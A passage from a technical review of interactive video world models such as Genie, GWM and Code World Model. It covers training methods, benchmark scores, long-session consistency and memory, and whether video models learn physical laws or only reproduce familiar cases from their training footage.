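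Self Forcing, also from 2025, trains the model on its own rollouts. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes the procedure. The model generates one block and caches its intermediate results, so it doesn't have to recompute the past at every pass. It then generates the next block from that cache and continues to the end of the rollout. By then the video no longer matches any recording, so there is no correct next frame to compare it with. Distribution matching suits this situation because it only measures whether the rollout looks like real video.

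To limit memory use, Self Forcing does not pass corrections back through the cache. If a small error in block 2 ruins block 5, training corrects block 5 but not the error in block 2 that caused the problem. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that colour shifts and blurring have appeared even in models trained this way, so the mismatch between training and play is not the only cause of drift.

### From *Doom* to Genie 4

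The first playable models each imitated a particular game. GameGAN (2020) learned *Doom* and *Pac-Man*, but according to the survey *World Models*, unstable training limited its use. DIAMOND then applied diffusion to Atari games. GameNGen ran *Doom* at 20 frames a second on one of Google's TPU chips. Valevski and colleagues report that people comparing short clips did a little better than chance at telling GameNGen's output from the real game, even when the clips came after five minutes of play. The survey's description of the output as indistinguishable from the real game is therefore slightly too strong.

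Decart and Etched released a similar imitation of *Minecraft*, called Oasis, to the public. In *Genie 2*, a blog post about Google's system, Willison noted that looking straight up at the sky was enough to make Oasis lose the current location and generate a different one.

Later systems generate many kinds of world:

| System | Announced | Controls | Speed | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
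| Genie 1 | February 2024 | Eight latent actions | 25 sampling steps per frame | Short clips |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Keyboard and mouse | Real time only at lower quality | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Navigation, text events | 24 frames/s | A few minutes |
| GWM-1 | December 2025 | Camera pose, robot commands or audio | Real time | Up to 2 minutes |
| GWM Worlds 2 | September 2026 | Camera, text actions | 24 frames/s | No preset limit |
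| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Keyboard, mouse, live text | Real time | About a minute |

Genie 3 added the ability to change the world with text while it is running, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025, *Genie 3*) call promptable world events. Google opened the system to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a family of three separately trained models, for explorable places, talking characters and robots. The model for places started from a static scene. Its successor, GWM Worlds 2, takes a prompt with two parts. The lasting part describes the scene, the characters and "laws" such as gravity. The changing part is a stream of camera movements and short text instructions, each with a start and end time and addressed to either a character or the scene. Users can also assign keys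 to instructions they use often.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version of Google's Genie on 27 October. The new model adds sound, and Google's Gemini models help steer it. Only selected testers had access when *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the launch, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page now lists subscribers and developers too. A session lasts about a minute, less than in Genie 3.

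One interesting change is that separate models now plan the task and render the scene. In an experiment with robots, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps as text captions to Genie 4, which renders the scene. A smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also monitors the frames as they arrive, plans steps and checks whether they have happened, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

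Genie 4 is still more than a renderer in Yue and colleagues' sense, because it has to determine how the arm and the cup move from a caption such as "pick up the cup". But the language model now handles the part of $F$ that determines which event comes next. Its list of completed steps is also a small piece of state, written in plain words that a person could read and check. The list contains no positions or speeds, so it would record that a ball went behind a screen but not when the ball should come out.

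### Moving, acting and rewriting

When a user moves the camera, the model has to show the same scene from a new position, which tests how well it represents space, though the world itself need not change. When a user acts on an object, the model has to work out how the world changes as a result, so this is the best test of whether it predicts dynamics. A user can also change the world by text, for example by typing "rain begins", and the model then has to depict an event that needs no cause inside the scene.

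Systems support some of these kinds of control better than others. In Genie 3, users could move freely and change the scene with text, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that characters could directly perform only a limited range of actions.

WBench scores each kind of interaction separately. It has 289 test cases, each a sequence of two to nine instructions in one scene. For navigation, software estimates the camera's path from the generated video and compares it with the path that the commands should produce. For events and character actions, a vision-language model answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event happened and whether it finished. For switches between first-person and third-person view, the video has to pass all three checks. WBench can also test models that generate separate clips, by giving them the last frame of each clip and a new instruction to generate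 the next one.

The table groups the 20 models that Ying and colleagues tested. Among the clip makers, it separates three commercial models (Seedance 1.5, Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0) from six open ones, including YUME 1.5, which its developers tuned for navigation. All scores are out of 100.

| Type of control | Commercial, text-driven | Open, text-driven | Camera-controlled | Key-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
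| Navigation | 68.1 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
| Changing the world by text | 81.9 | 53.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Character acts | 83.0 | 47.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Switching viewpoint | 51.7 | 20.2 | not tested | not tested |

Commercial clip makers are far better than open ones at depicting events and actions, but no better at navigation, where models with camera or key controls are about ten points ahead. The open model HY-World 1.5 had the highest navigation score, 87.5, and Genie 3 scored 73.3. Navigation scores also fall fastest, dropping 33 points between the first instruction and the fourth or later ones, because each error in position carries over into the next move.

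The scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the scoring rules differ. A video in which nothing happens could earn 20 points for an event by passing the check for anomalies, while a viewpoint switch that fails one check earns nothing. The low scores for switching are therefore partly due to its stricter rule.

The untested cells are a bigger gap. WBench gives actions on objects and changes to the world only as text, so Ying and colleagues scored them only for text-driven models. That leaves out Genie 3's text events, and GWM Worlds 2 and Genie 4 came out after the benchmark. So WBench didn't measure how the systems that respond in real time handle objects. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which covers 14 models and six kinds of task, reports trade-offs between image quality and control, but leaves real-time performance to future work.

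### A response is not yet the right consequence

Suppose a user locks a door in a generated castle, walks away, comes back and presses "open". Popular AI points out that a game engine stores whether a door is locked. A frame-by-frame model can rely only on its history, and a locked door looks the same as an unlocked one. If most doors in the training footage open when someone pulls them, this one will probably open too. The model responded to the key press at once, and the video may look perfect, but the result is wrong because the door was locked.

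The two standards are easy to write down. A model responds to actions if its predictions differ between them:

$$p_\theta(v' \mid h, a_1) \neq p_\theta(v' \mid h, a_2)$$

It gets consequences right if, for every action, its predictions match those of the world it simulates:

$$p_\theta(v' \mid h, a) \approx p(v' \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $v'$ is the next frame, $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution and $p$ is the true one. A model that turned left whenever the user pressed "right" would fully meet the first standard. The working boundary of Generation 3, real-time video that responds to navigation signals, requires little more than that standard.

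When a user presses an arrow key, Genie 2 has to identify the character and move it, rather than the trees or clouds. Parker-Holder and colleagues show it doing this with a robot, but they also show failures. In one, a character does parkour when he should be snowboarding, and in another, a ghost appears in a garden while the user does nothing.

WBench's navigation score falls between the two standards. It measures whether the camera moved in the right direction, so reversed controls would lose points, but it doesn't measure anything else in the scene. Matrix-Game 3.0 ranked third for navigation but last of the 11 camera- and key-controlled models for keeping the character steadily in view. Across all 20 models, navigation scores had almost no correlation with physics scores ($r = -0.15$), although 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

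In WBench, physics scores rose with video quality ($r = 0.84$), whereas Motamed and colleagues found almost no link between the two in Physics-IQ. Part of the difference may be that WBench, unlike Physics-IQ, uses AI models to grade physics, and these models may reward videos for looking good.

Text control makes consequences even harder to assess, because a prompt can state the outcome. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 describes a robot arm dropping liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". ReactiveGWM, a model of fighting games described in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), lets users write if-then rules for how an opponent reacts, so the instructions specify the consequence by design.

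A planner like Gemini can do the same without the user noticing. If a vase falls and breaks, the video model may have predicted the break, or the language model may have written "the vase breaks" in a caption. A tester would have to read the captions, or switch off the planner and drop the vase again, to tell which happened.

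## How long does a generated world stay consistent?

In August 2025 Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reached back about one minute. Other developers have since advertised sessions of half an hour, an hour or no fixed limit, but most of those figures describe how long image quality lasts. Benchmarks that test models by leaving a place and returning to it mostly run for a minute or less, and in one of them the models did worse with each return.

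### Length, image quality and memory

Developers use "long" for three different achievements. The easiest is duration. A model that generates video frame by frame has no built-in end, so it can run for an hour with enough hardware, even if the image is grey and blurred for the last fifty minutes. Stable image quality is harder, because the fiftieth minute has to look as sharp and as well lit as the first. Memory is harder still, because a place the user left has to contain the same things when the user comes back.

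Suppose a user walks through a generated forest for an hour. If the trees stay sharp throughout, the image quality is stable. If the user turns around and finds a different path from the one they just walked, the model has not retained the original path. A user who only walked forward would not notice.

*Frechet Forcing* (2026), a method for training long rollouts from short clips, pursues the second of these goals. It aims for a rollout that follows the user's actions and remains "a visually realistic continuation of its initial scene". Part of its training pulls the statistics of the generated latents towards those of a real clip, which keeps the scene's exposure and general look from drifting. The statistics could still match if the trees in a forest changed whenever they went out of view.

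The developers' own figures mix all three:

| System | Announced | Length | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Up to a minute | A consistent world, including parts that come back into view |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | A few minutes | Consistency, with about a minute of visual memory |
| RTFM | October 2025 | No limit | A world that will "never be forgotten" |
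| GWM-1 | December 2025 | Up to 2 minutes | Length of a session |
| LingBot-World 1.0 | January 2026 | Nearly 10 minutes | Stable generation |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | July 2026 | An hour | Clear textures and coherent structure |
| GWM Worlds 2 | September 2026 | No preset length | Length of a session |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | About a minute | Continuous interaction |
| Code World Model 2.0 | November 2026 | 30 minutes | A car race without a cut or reset |

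The one-hour figure comes from Robbyant, a robotics company within China's Ant Group. According to 3DM's *蚂蚁灵波世界模型2.0正式发布！两大首创* (2026), LingBot-World 2.0 ran for an hour without a break, with clear textures and a stable scene structure. This claim concerns image quality and doesn't establish whether a user could return to the starting point and recognise it. The one-hour figure may also not apply to the fastest version. 爱范儿's *LingBot-World 2.0 实测* (2026) attributes the advertised 60 frames a second to a distilled model with 1.3 billion parameters, while the main model has 14 billion.

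Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists around a minute of continuous interaction, though some press reports said two minutes. The company acknowledges that "object permanence can shift or drift over time", so objects may change or disappear when they shouldn't. This gets worse in longer sessions, after several complicated text edits, and when the user moves around the scene.

### Why rollouts go wrong

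A frame-by-frame model generates new frames from its own earlier output, so its mistakes carry forward. Suppose a generated red car loses 0.2 points of colour, on a scale of 100, with each block of four frames. The change between blocks is too small to notice, but a minute of video at 24 frames a second contains 360 blocks, so by the end the car has lost 72 points and is nearly white. These small errors add up to a large one because they all go in the same direction. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 4 points ($0.2 \times \sqrt{360}$).

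A fixed reference picture can hold them in check. Let $e_k$ be the error after block $k$, $\delta$ the new error in each block, and $\lambda$ the share of the existing error that the model corrects by comparing its output with the reference:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_k + \delta$$

Without correction, the error grows for as long as the rollout lasts. If each block adds $\delta$ = 0.2 points of error and the model corrects a fraction $\lambda$ = 5% of the accumulated error per block, the error levels off at $\delta/\lambda$, or 4 points, and stays there even after an hour. Many systems use the opening frame as the reference, or anchor, for this correction. The anchor can only stabilise what it shows, so it helps with a car that stays in view but does little for a room the user enters ten minutes later.

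Engineers can also train the network to recover from damaged input. During training, *ContextRenderer* (2026) mixes noise into the past latents, up to a share of one third, but keeps the anchor clean. Some training passes use undamaged history so that the model doesn't lose quality on clean input.

The limited window, which made a model lose track of the ball behind the screen, is a separate cause of inconsistency, even when every frame is flawless. When a user returns to a room that has dropped out of the window, the model generates a plausible new one. Wang, Chen and colleagues write the approximation behind this as $S_t \approx O_{t-k:t}$, where the last $k$ observations stand in for the state of the whole world.

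Training data also makes long-range consistency harder to learn. *Infinite-World* (2026) points out that videos in standard datasets rarely return to the same place from many viewpoints. A network trained on them therefore gets little practice at reproducing views from much earlier in a video.

### What a minute of history costs

The obvious fix is to keep every frame in the input. One minute at 24 frames a second is 1,440 frames, which a compression network that merges every four frames into one reduces to 360 steps. If each patch of 16 × 16 pixels becomes one token (the network's unit of input), a 720p frame (1280 × 720 pixels) takes 80 × 45, or 3,600 tokens. The full minute takes 360 × 3,600, or about 1.3 million tokens.

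To produce the next step, the network compares each of its 3,600 new tokens with all the earlier ones. That takes about 4.7 billion comparisons in every layer on every denoising pass, up from 13 million for the first step. The network still has to produce four frames every 167 milliseconds.

A cache saves the network from processing the old frames again, but it takes up memory. A fairly small transformer might have 30 layers and store two lists of 1,536 numbers for each token in each layer. At two bytes per number, each token needs 184 kilobytes and the minute needs about 239 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 seconds of history would fill it and leave no room for the model.

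In *RTFM* (2025), the announcement of its Real-Time Frame Model, the start-up World Labs similarly estimates that 4K video at 60 frames a second would require over 100,000 tokens a second. An hour of persistence would need a context of well over 100 million tokens, which the company calls neither feasible nor economical on today's hardware. Yet the company also promises in the announcement, "You can interact with RTFM forever and the world will never be forgotten."

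Both statements can be true only if RTFM leaves most of its history out of the computation and always keeps the part it needs. The announcement lists persistence as a design principle, but elsewhere it describes worlds that last as long as someone interacts with them as part of an "ambitious target", not as a measured result. RTFM's task is also narrower than the promise of persistence suggests. It receives pictures of a scene and generates views of it from other positions. In some demonstrations, World Labs pairs it with Marble, the company's 3D world generator, so the scene exists before RTFM starts. Keeping that scene's walls in place is easier than keeping track of what a user has done to it.

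### Keeping less and finding it again

Most real-time systems use a sliding window, which keeps a cache of recent frames and discards older ones. This keeps the computation per frame constant, but the model can no longer refer to anything outside the window. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) shows the effect with paths that leave a place, visit another and return. With a sliding window alone, the original scene looked different on return. The paper's method, WorldTrace, stores earlier material and restored the scene's original appearance.

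Another approach labels each saved frame with the camera's position and direction. When the user turns back towards a doorway, the system looks up old frames that show the same area and adds them to the input. Eight retrieved steps contain 28,800 tokens, a forty-fifth of the tokens in the full minute. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines memory retrieval with speeds of up to 40 frames a second, which shows that this kind of lookup can work in real time. But *Infinite-World* reports that camera positions are often inaccurate. If the estimated direction is off by 10 degrees and the view is 70 degrees wide, the retrieved doorway appears about a seventh of the picture's width from where it belongs.

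Retrieved frames also show the world as it was when they were generated. If a user left a bath running when it was half full and came back a minute later, the best-matching frame would show it half full. The model still has to infer what has changed since.

Some systems store a world's 3D structure instead of pictures of it. 科技行者's *L3G-World* (2026) describes one that keeps a 3D memory in latent form. A stored wall stays in place when the camera turns, and the system can draw it from angles that no earlier frame covered. Moving things need more work, and *PlayGen2* (2026) describes two attempts. PERSIST learns how a world made of small cubes changes, while LiveWorld keeps off-screen characters active by generating local videos of them and converting these into moving 3D points. Parker-Holder and Fruchter, whose Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model, argue that worlds generated frame by frame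 are far more dynamic and rich than worlds that depend on such a model.

The most efficient method, which Wang, Chen and colleagues call explicit state, compresses all of the past into a record of fixed size, like the memory $h_t$ in Bai and colleagues' ladder. At each step an encoder adds the new observation to the record, then discards the observation. Each frame therefore takes no more compute after an hour than after a second. The drawback is that the encoder discards information before anyone knows where the user will go next. If the record is the size of one latent step, a minute of video has to shrink 360-fold, and details like the carving on a castle wall are likely to be lost. *Infinite-World* reports severe loss of information from a cruder version of this method, which stores old frames at lower resolution.

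### Leaving the state to code

An ordinary program can store the position and speed of the ball behind the screen indefinitely and without error. In 2026 several teams therefore moved the state out of the video model. *Code World Model* (2026), published in August, describes the arrangement:

1. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, builds the world as code, and the code updates the state as events unfold.
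2. The code turns the state into a proxy, a crude video that shows where everything is without realistic surfaces. A person might appear as a box.
3. A video model turns the proxy and a text prompt into realistic footage.

The team also examined passing the state to the video model as structured text, but this had practical limits. A proxy specifies positions and timing frame by frame.

*AgentGarten* (2026) puts this formally. If the state includes the camera's position, its equations fit the earlier split between a world model $F$ and a renderer $R$:

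$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, a_t), \qquad P_t = H(S_t), \qquad V_t = R(V_{<t}, P_{\le t}, V_0, y)$$

Here $F$ is a program that computes the next state from the current one and the action $a$. The function $H$ draws the proxy frame $P$. The video model $R$ makes the frame $V_t$ from its earlier frames, the proxy frames so far, a reference image $V_0$ and a text $y$. $F$ does not take any frame $V$ as input, so a badly drawn frame cannot corrupt the state. Errors can still build up in the frames, because $R$ continues from its own earlier ones.

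*Code World Model 2.0: Towards Infinite Controllable Video Generation*, from Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University, addresses that remaining problem (title as given in Local Model Watch's *「invoker-render-1.0」33Bの因果的ストリーミングDiT動画生成モデル*, 2026). Its 33-billion-parameter video model, Invoker-Render, combines a fixed reference picture with a limited window of recent frames, so it can continue for as long as proxy frames arrive.

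According to 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026), the team first trained the network on real history, some of it with reconstruction errors mixed in, then distilled it to four steps, and finally trained it on its own long rollouts. In the 30-minute race, the car's bodywork, the road and the light stay fairly consistent. A race is a favourable case because the most important object, the car, never leaves the screen and matches the reference picture throughout.

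The team also compared Invoker-Render with three other renderers on 140 test sequences. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged pairs of anonymous videos and preferred Invoker-Render overall in 92.9%, 82.9% and 62.9% of the comparisons. In other models' videos, an underwater reef turned into bright sky, a deer lost its antlers and a red sports car faded to off-white. The ratings covered image quality, structure and motion, likeness to the reference, and overall preference, but not whether a place looked the same on a second visit.

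Speed is also a constraint. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), an earlier streaming version of Code World Model needed 5.1 seconds on one Nvidia H200 to make 17 frames, or 0.7 seconds of video. The 2.0 release includes software that spreads the work over eight processors. Local Model Watch cautions that the model's "24 frames a second" is the video's playback rate, not the speed at which the system generates it.

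Coding agents can also write worlds as programs. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) found that the best agents' programs run almost every time, but a program that runs can still build a scene that falls apart or breaks physical rules. After GPT-6 Astra repaired technical errors in failed programs, many more of them ran, but the quality of the worlds improved much less.

Even good code may not contain enough detail. *Ref-Renderer* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a video that starts in a bathroom and moves into a bedroom. A model that received only depth maps and text put the bed in the right place but gave it a dark frame instead of a curved metal headboard. The geometry specified the bed's position but not its appearance, so the model could generate a different bed on every visit. *Ref-Renderer* adds a separate store of reference pictures for objects outside the opening view.

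The image can also show a change that the stored state lacks. In *Zing-1.0* (2026), a game engine holds the state, and generated frames never feed back into it. If the video model painted a crack in a window, the window would still be whole in the engine, and the crack could vanish by the next visit. *Toward Social World Models* (2026) treats this as a strength, because stray changes in the image don't count as facts about the world. It also separates correct execution from faithful drawing, so a researcher can tell which one failed.

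### Going away and coming back

*Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026) includes a demonstration in which the camera turns away from a wall with the words "Coding World System" on it, then turns back. ABot-World's picture deteriorated badly, Matrix-Game 3.0 lost the words, and LingBot-World didn't follow the camera command and repeated frames. The paper's own system, which stores the wall in code, kept the words in place. This is a single scene chosen by that system's developers, but it shows that a model with memory retrieval, such as Matrix-Game 3.0, can still lose a conspicuous slogan.

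Broader tests need something to compare the second visit with. The benchmark in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) takes 300 filmed scenes and plays the camera's path out and back, so the last frame should match the first pixel by pixel. The longest absence in its 81 frames is short, about three seconds at 24 frames a second, and the method works only if nothing in the scene moves. The benchmark in *Addressable Memory* compares the second visit with the model's own first visit, so it works for invented worlds. However, a model that always produced the same blur would also match its first visit very well.

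*R2M-Bench* (2026) corrects for this by also comparing ordinary moments in the same video. If the frames at departure and return have a similarity of 0.90, but two other frames, equally far apart in time and showing different places, have a similarity of 0.88, the model was showing nearly the same picture all along. The benchmark applies this check to seven models on 300 leave-and-return cases. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), a system that divides the work between coding agents and a video model, reports the leading result on it, but still lists unnatural motion, unstable transitions and departures from the scene settings as weaknesses.

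Scoring rules can also hide failures. *WorldMark* (2026) counts two views as a return if they are at least two seconds apart, and it skips cases in which the model didn't follow the camera command. Skipping them avoids mistaking poor steering for poor memory, but a model that rarely turns around when told to gets fewer memory tests.

A model can fail to reproduce a place on return because it has forgotten the scene or because errors built up along the way. *SceneMemBench* (2026) separates these causes with two versions of the test. In one, the model receives the true history and generates only the short return, so it has little time to drift. In the other, it generates the whole journey from the opening view. A model that passes only the first version can recall a scene, but errors in its own rollout keep it from using that ability. The benchmark also tests returns from a new angle, which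 a model can't pass by copying an old frame.

The broadest results come from *WorldMemBench* (2026), which sends nine models back to the same places repeatedly. No model led on all four of the benchmark's dimensions, and memory got worse with each return, even after the researchers controlled for how well the models left and came back. On the benchmark's measures of static scenes, automatic scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos 78.5% to 92.5% of the time.

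WorldMemBench also lists the lengths of seven earlier benchmarks. The longest runs for 60 seconds, one-sixtieth of an hour-long session. Memory that already weakens after a few returns to a scene in a short test gives little reason to expect consistency for an hour, though a system that stores old scenes well might decline more slowly.

### Whose state is it?

Code World Model 2.0's 30 minutes of consistency and Genie 3's one minute reflect different abilities. Genie 3's network has to keep track of the world through its own record of past frames. In Code World Model 2.0, a program keeps track of the world, so the transition function $F$ is ordinary software and the video model supplies the renderer $R$. The complete system simulates a world, but its video model resembles a graphics card, as 机器之心 describes it in a headline. The 30 minutes therefore isn't evidence that a video generator has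 learned how the world changes.

The division between the program and the video model is not completely clean. When the proxy shows a person as a simple box, Invoker-Render has to generate the steps and the swing of the arms, which is a small part of the dynamics. *Programmable World Model* (2026) describes a range of such arrangements, in which a sparser structural signal leaves more of the motion to the video model. A coding agent is also a learned model, so some learned knowledge of the world goes into the program, but that knowledge comes from a language model rather than the video generator.

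PlayGen2 takes a middle route that better fits the definition of a world model. A trained network updates an explicit 3D state over time, so the memory doesn't depend on old frames, and the state can be inspected and edited. The video generator is only one component of this world model.

World Labs would object that hand-designed structure has a poor record in AI, and that simple methods which improve with more computing power tend to outperform it. Cheaper computing would allow longer windows, and a network with a complete history could in principle recover anything the frames reveal. But an hour of history at 720p is 78 million tokens, and no developer in the table has shown an hour of memory without storing the state outside the window. Google DeepMind uses Gemini models alongside Genie 4's video model to help keep its worlds coherent.

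## Do video models learn physical laws or reproduce familiar cases?

On the evidence so far, video models mostly reproduce familiar cases, although they can combine them in new ways. They predict accurately under conditions that their training footage covered, but their errors grow sharply outside that range. When a prompt specifies weaker gravity or a faster push, current models rarely change the motion to match. Training on footage with varied physical conditions reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

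A video model could generate a correct clip of a falling ball because it learned a physical law or because it trained on thousands of similar clips, so benchmarks of ordinary video can't distinguish the two. Researchers tell them apart by controlling the training data, or by changing one cause and checking whether the right things change with it.

### Shapes in a simulated world

In late 2024 a research team trained video models from scratch on footage from a two-dimensional physics simulator, so the team knew exactly what each model's training data contained. The models followed Sora's general design, combining a compression network with a diffusion transformer. Each model generated the rest of a clip from its opening.

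The team started with three simple events: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a thrown ball falling. For these, the models received the first three frames, enough to show how fast things were moving. Software found the balls in each generated frame and compared their velocities $v$ with the simulator's velocities $\hat v$:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t-\hat v^i_t\right|$$

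Here $N$ is the number of balls and $T$ is the set of usable frames. The team then enlarged the training set from 30,000 to 3 million clips and the model from about 22 million to 310 million parameters.

Larger models and datasets reduced the error on new clips whose speeds and sizes fell within the training range. For constant motion, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The measuring software had an error of 0.010 on real simulator footage, so there was little room for improvement.

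When balls were faster, slower, larger or smaller than those in training, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error within the training range. More training data did not consistently reduce the error. A mid-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as its training set grew tenfold at each step.

New combinations of familiar things fell in between. For this test the team put four objects out of a possible eight into each scene, which allows 70 combinations, and kept 10 of them out of training. The objects started at rest, so the models received only the first frame. People then marked the videos that looked physically wrong:

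| Combinations in training | Wrong videos, familiar combinations | Wrong videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of clips rose from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of combinations grew. But the model trained on only six combinations handled those six well, so it was limited more by the variety of its training data than by the amount. Model size also mattered, since a smaller network trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

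### How the models matched new cases to old ones

The team also trained some models only on slow and fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, these models tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled one of the two groups. When the team narrowed the gap between the groups, the models handled medium speeds correctly. In collisions, the models handled speeds surrounded by training examples but failed at speeds outside the training range.

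Another experiment trained a model only on fast balls, some moving left to right and others right to left. When a slow ball started out moving right, the model sometimes reversed its direction. A model trained only on rightward motion never did this. The first model probably did so because fast balls moving left were among the closest training examples to a slow ball moving right.

To find out which features the models use to match a new case to their training examples, the team trained them on, for example, red balls and blue squares, then showed them a red square. The red square turned into a ball right after the opening frames, and a blue ball turned into a square. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour outweighed shape. Tests of other pairs of features showed that the models prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape.

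Even so, the models did more than replay training clips. One model was trained on clips in which either a red ball or a blue square moved while the other stood still, and it correctly generated both moving at once. Another combined a collision between balls with a bounce off a wall, after training only on clips that showed one or the other.

### What later work has answered

The finding that scale doesn't fix extrapolation has held up. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) still cites it and describes models as copying the nearest example from training. But researchers have since found that changing the training objective or the network design helps.

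*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes fine-tuning an open video model on simulated motion, then testing it on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps. The model's acceleration error nearly doubled on these unfamiliar cases. Adding a training reward for constant acceleration improved every measure on them.

*Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) goes further. Its model trained only inside a limited range on five physics tasks and extrapolated far better than a standard video diffusion model, despite being much smaller. It works on rates of change. The network predicts only the third-order and higher changes, and ordinary arithmetic adds these up into acceleration, speed and position. A simplified version for a falling ball is

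$$a_{t+1}=a_t+j_t\,\delta,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\delta,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the time between frames and $j_t$, the change in acceleration, is all that the network supplies. Under constant gravity $j_t$ is zero whether the ball is fast or slow, so a network that has learned to output zero for slow balls has little new to learn for fast ones. Much of the extrapolation therefore probably comes from the arithmetic that the engineers built in. The result shows that a video model can extrapolate, but it doesn't show that a standard one will learn to do so from more footage.

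### Teaching a large model to drop things

The 2024 models were trained only on simulated videos, whereas commercial models are trained on large amounts of real footage. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn about falling from such footage. They filmed 361 drops, each starting with an object hanging from an invisible wire, and gave the first frame of each to eight models, including Sora and Kling 1.5. In many of the generated videos the object never moved, and in some it went up.

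The team then fine-tuned one of the eight, Open-Sora, on 5,000 simulated drops. Its average position error on the real drops fell from 0.175 to 0.076, while the best untuned model scored 0.138. Further training that rewarded motion close to the simulator's reduced the error to 0.067. The earlier training on general footage also helped, since the same network did not reach comparable results when trained on the 5,000 drops from random starting weights.

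Fine-tuning did not produce a general law of falling. The training objects were one to three metres from the camera and fell from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. When the team moved objects up to five metres away or dropped them from up to 2.5 metres, the average error in landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. For comparison, a fall of 2.5 metres takes 0.71 seconds.

The model also got the odds wrong. A single picture can't show whether an object is small and near or large and far away, so one image is compatible with many falling times. For an object at a given place in the image, the drop height $h$ rises linearly with the distance $Z$ from the camera, at some rate $\beta$. Since $h=\tfrac12 gt^2$, a small change in distance changes the falling time by an amount that satisfies $\beta\,dZ = gt\,dt$. If every distance between $Z_{\min}$ and $Z_{\max}$ is equally likely, the falling times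 follow

$$p(t)=\frac{g\,t}{\beta\,(Z_{\max}-Z_{\min})}$$

between the shortest and longest possible times. A fall of 0.6 seconds should therefore be twice as likely as one of 0.3 seconds, if both are possible.

Li, Michel and colleagues trained the model on drops with this built-in ambiguity, then generated 128 videos from each of 50 images. In all 50 cases, the falling times differed from the correct distribution by more than chance would explain. Yet each video was plausible on its own, because its falling time was correct for some distance. A model can therefore generate physically possible clips in the wrong proportions, which would violate Generation 4's requirement about frequencies. The statistical test detects a mismatch but doesn't measure its size, so the mismatch may have been small.

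### Why average performance says little about a change

Suppose that in some training footage every bowling ball is black and knocks over a skittle, while every beach ball is yellow and bounces off. One model learns that heavy balls knock skittles over, and another learns that black balls do. They make the same prediction for every training clip, so training can't favour either. If someone paints a beach ball black, the first model correctly predicts that the skittle will stay standing, and the second predicts that it will fall.

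In the notation of causal inference, where $do(\cdot)$ marks a deliberate change:

$$p(\text{falls}\mid \text{black})=1,\qquad p(\text{falls}\mid \text{beach ball},\,do(\text{black}))=0$$

The first number is how often something happens in the footage. A billion more clips of the same kind would confirm it without revealing the second number. The red square that turned into a ball is a simple example of the same problem, since colour and shape always went together in training.

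Average scores can hide such failures even when a test includes them. Suppose one test clip in a hundred lies outside the training range. With the 2024 errors, the largest model's average error would be $0.99\times0.012+0.01\times0.427$, or about 0.016, which is still lower than the smallest model's 0.022 on familiar clips alone.

Wang, Deng and colleagues argue that current world models make physical errors because they sample from a conditional distribution rather than solve for how a physical system evolves. But that distribution would match the physical law if the model's input included every relevant cause and the footage covered every combination of causes. Real footage meets neither condition, since a camera can't record an object's mass and almost everything it films is in Earth's gravity. *CRONOS* (2026) therefore recommends changing the input in controlled ways and checking whether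 the prediction responds appropriately.

### Asking for a particular gravity

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, did this with numbers. They simulated five simple systems, such as a projectile, a pendulum and a bouncing ball, and varied one quantity at a time. A video model received an opening picture and a prompt that specified the quantity, for instance the strength of gravity. Software tracked the object in the generated video, fitted the known law and recovered the value that the motion implied, $\hat\theta$. The main result is the slope $\beta$ in

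$$\hat\theta \approx \alpha+\beta\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the requested value. A model that follows the request has a slope of 1, and one that ignores it has a slope of 0. On footage from the simulator itself, the software found a slope of 1.0001.

The team tested three open models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter. For the projectile, all three had slopes close to 0. LTX-Video mostly left the object hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt described violent acceleration on Jupiter. CogVideoX made it fall smoothly at a rate that depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. With one seed, the implied gravity was about 11.4 metres per second squared for every requested value from 5 to 15, and with another it was about 7.1.

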